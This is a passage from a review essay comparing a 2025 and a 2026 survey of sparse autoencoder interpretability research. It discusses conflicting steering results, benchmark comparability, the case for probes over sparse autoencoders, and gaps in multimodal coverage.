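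The paper's text and bibliography omit several important studies: SAEBench, the standard test suite; AxBench, one of the main negative results on steering; the work by Leask and colleagues on canonical features; and the comparison of training runs by Paulo and Belrose. The register may include some of them, since the paper cites fewer works than the survey counts.

### Why results that seem to conflict may not

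The second survey is better than the first at explaining disagreements. For instance, two studies of language identity have opposite aims. *CLaS-Bench* tries to strengthen the signal for a language so that a model answers in that language. LangSAE, a 2026 method for multilingual search, removes the signal so that a query can match documents in other languages. If both succeed, they show different things about how useful a "language feature" is.

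The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. In a 2026 study of sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, amplifying a group of latents raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt, from a starting score of 45, and by 3 points with another, from 86. The second prompt left less room for improvement, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't establish whether this caused the difference.

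The choice of test questions can also make forgetting rates incomparable. Farrell and colleagues tried to remove biological knowledge from two Gemma models. They tested only questions that a model answered correctly regardless of the order of the answer options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model and 522 for the other. This is a reasonable way to find knowledge that a model reliably has, but a forgetting rate on 14% of the questions can't be compared directly with a rate on the full set.

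Another method, LatDefuse, corrects wrong answers caused by distracting documents. It adjusts latents until the model favours the correct answer, which someone must supply. The result shows that the model can still produce the right answer, but not that the method could correct errors when nobody knows the answer.

The survey reports figures carefully, but some of its warnings appear only in the appendices, such as the warning that *CLaS-Bench* gives conflicting strengths for its sparse autoencoder method.

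### How the assessment changed

In 2025, Shu and colleagues presented sparse autoencoders as a promising way to separate mixed features into interpretable ones. They listed incomplete dictionaries, limited theory, reconstruction errors and heavy computation as remaining problems, and noted that editing latents often fails to affect a model's predictions. They also cited *AxBench* and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, but they left the comparison with probes to an appendix, and their closing list of challenges doesn't mention that simpler methods often work better.

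By October 2026, that comparison had become central. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying directions taken straight from a model's activations when the goal is to control its output. They consider a sparse autoencoder more attractive when a reusable set of latents helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions, or when it has been shown to be more precise or to cost less.

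New evidence explains much of the second survey's greater caution. In the months between the surveys, researchers found that partly random dictionaries could score well and that many latents could share one description. The second survey was also written to test claims, so it would probably have been more cautious even without these findings.

The earlier view still influences new work. In October 2026, Dugan and colleagues described latents as "highly monosemantic" and cited the 2025 survey, which summarizes other people's findings and doesn't establish that this is generally true. The mistake has little effect on their text detector, because they kept only latents whose descriptions had predicted activity well. Researchers who skipped this check would have less reason to trust their labels.

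### Wider reviews and remaining gaps

Both surveys are narrower than the reviews of mechanistic interpretability. Shu and colleagues cite one of these broader reviews, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), including for the criticism that the field pays too little attention to older work on similar problems. Their appendix addresses this by linking sparse autoencoders to sparse coding and earlier research on disentangled representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) covers the unsolved problems of the wider field.

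Two reviews from 2026 help place sparse autoencoders among other tools. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller and colleagues) organises the field around causal mediators, the parts of a model through which an input affects the output. A mediator could be a neuron, an attention head or a latent, so this approach doesn't assume that a dictionary is the right place to start. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang and colleagues) is more practical. It covers ways to find and change parts of a model to improve its alignment, abilities or efficiency, and includes checks for unwanted effects.

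The two dedicated surveys cover little work beyond text. In the later one, only 12 of the 138 studies mainly concern speech or multimodal work, and 11 of those are dated 2026. They include work on Whisper's audio frames and on CLIP. The survey warns that findings about the geometry of text features may not carry over to such models. Neither survey reviews work on proteins, genomes or robots, where the available labels and possible experiments are quite different. The four-way distinction still applies there. For example, a protein latent can match a database label without being part of the computation that predicts a hidden amino acid.

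The 2025 survey is the place to start for finding out what a particular variant does or which paper introduced it, but the formulas should come from the papers it cites. The 2026 survey is better for planning an experiment or judging a published claim, though it needs to be read alongside SAEBench and *AxBench*. Readers who haven't decided whether to use a sparse autoencoder would do better to begin with the review by Mueller and colleagues, which compares different units of explanation. For work on images, proteins or robots, the original studies are a better starting point than either dedicated survey.
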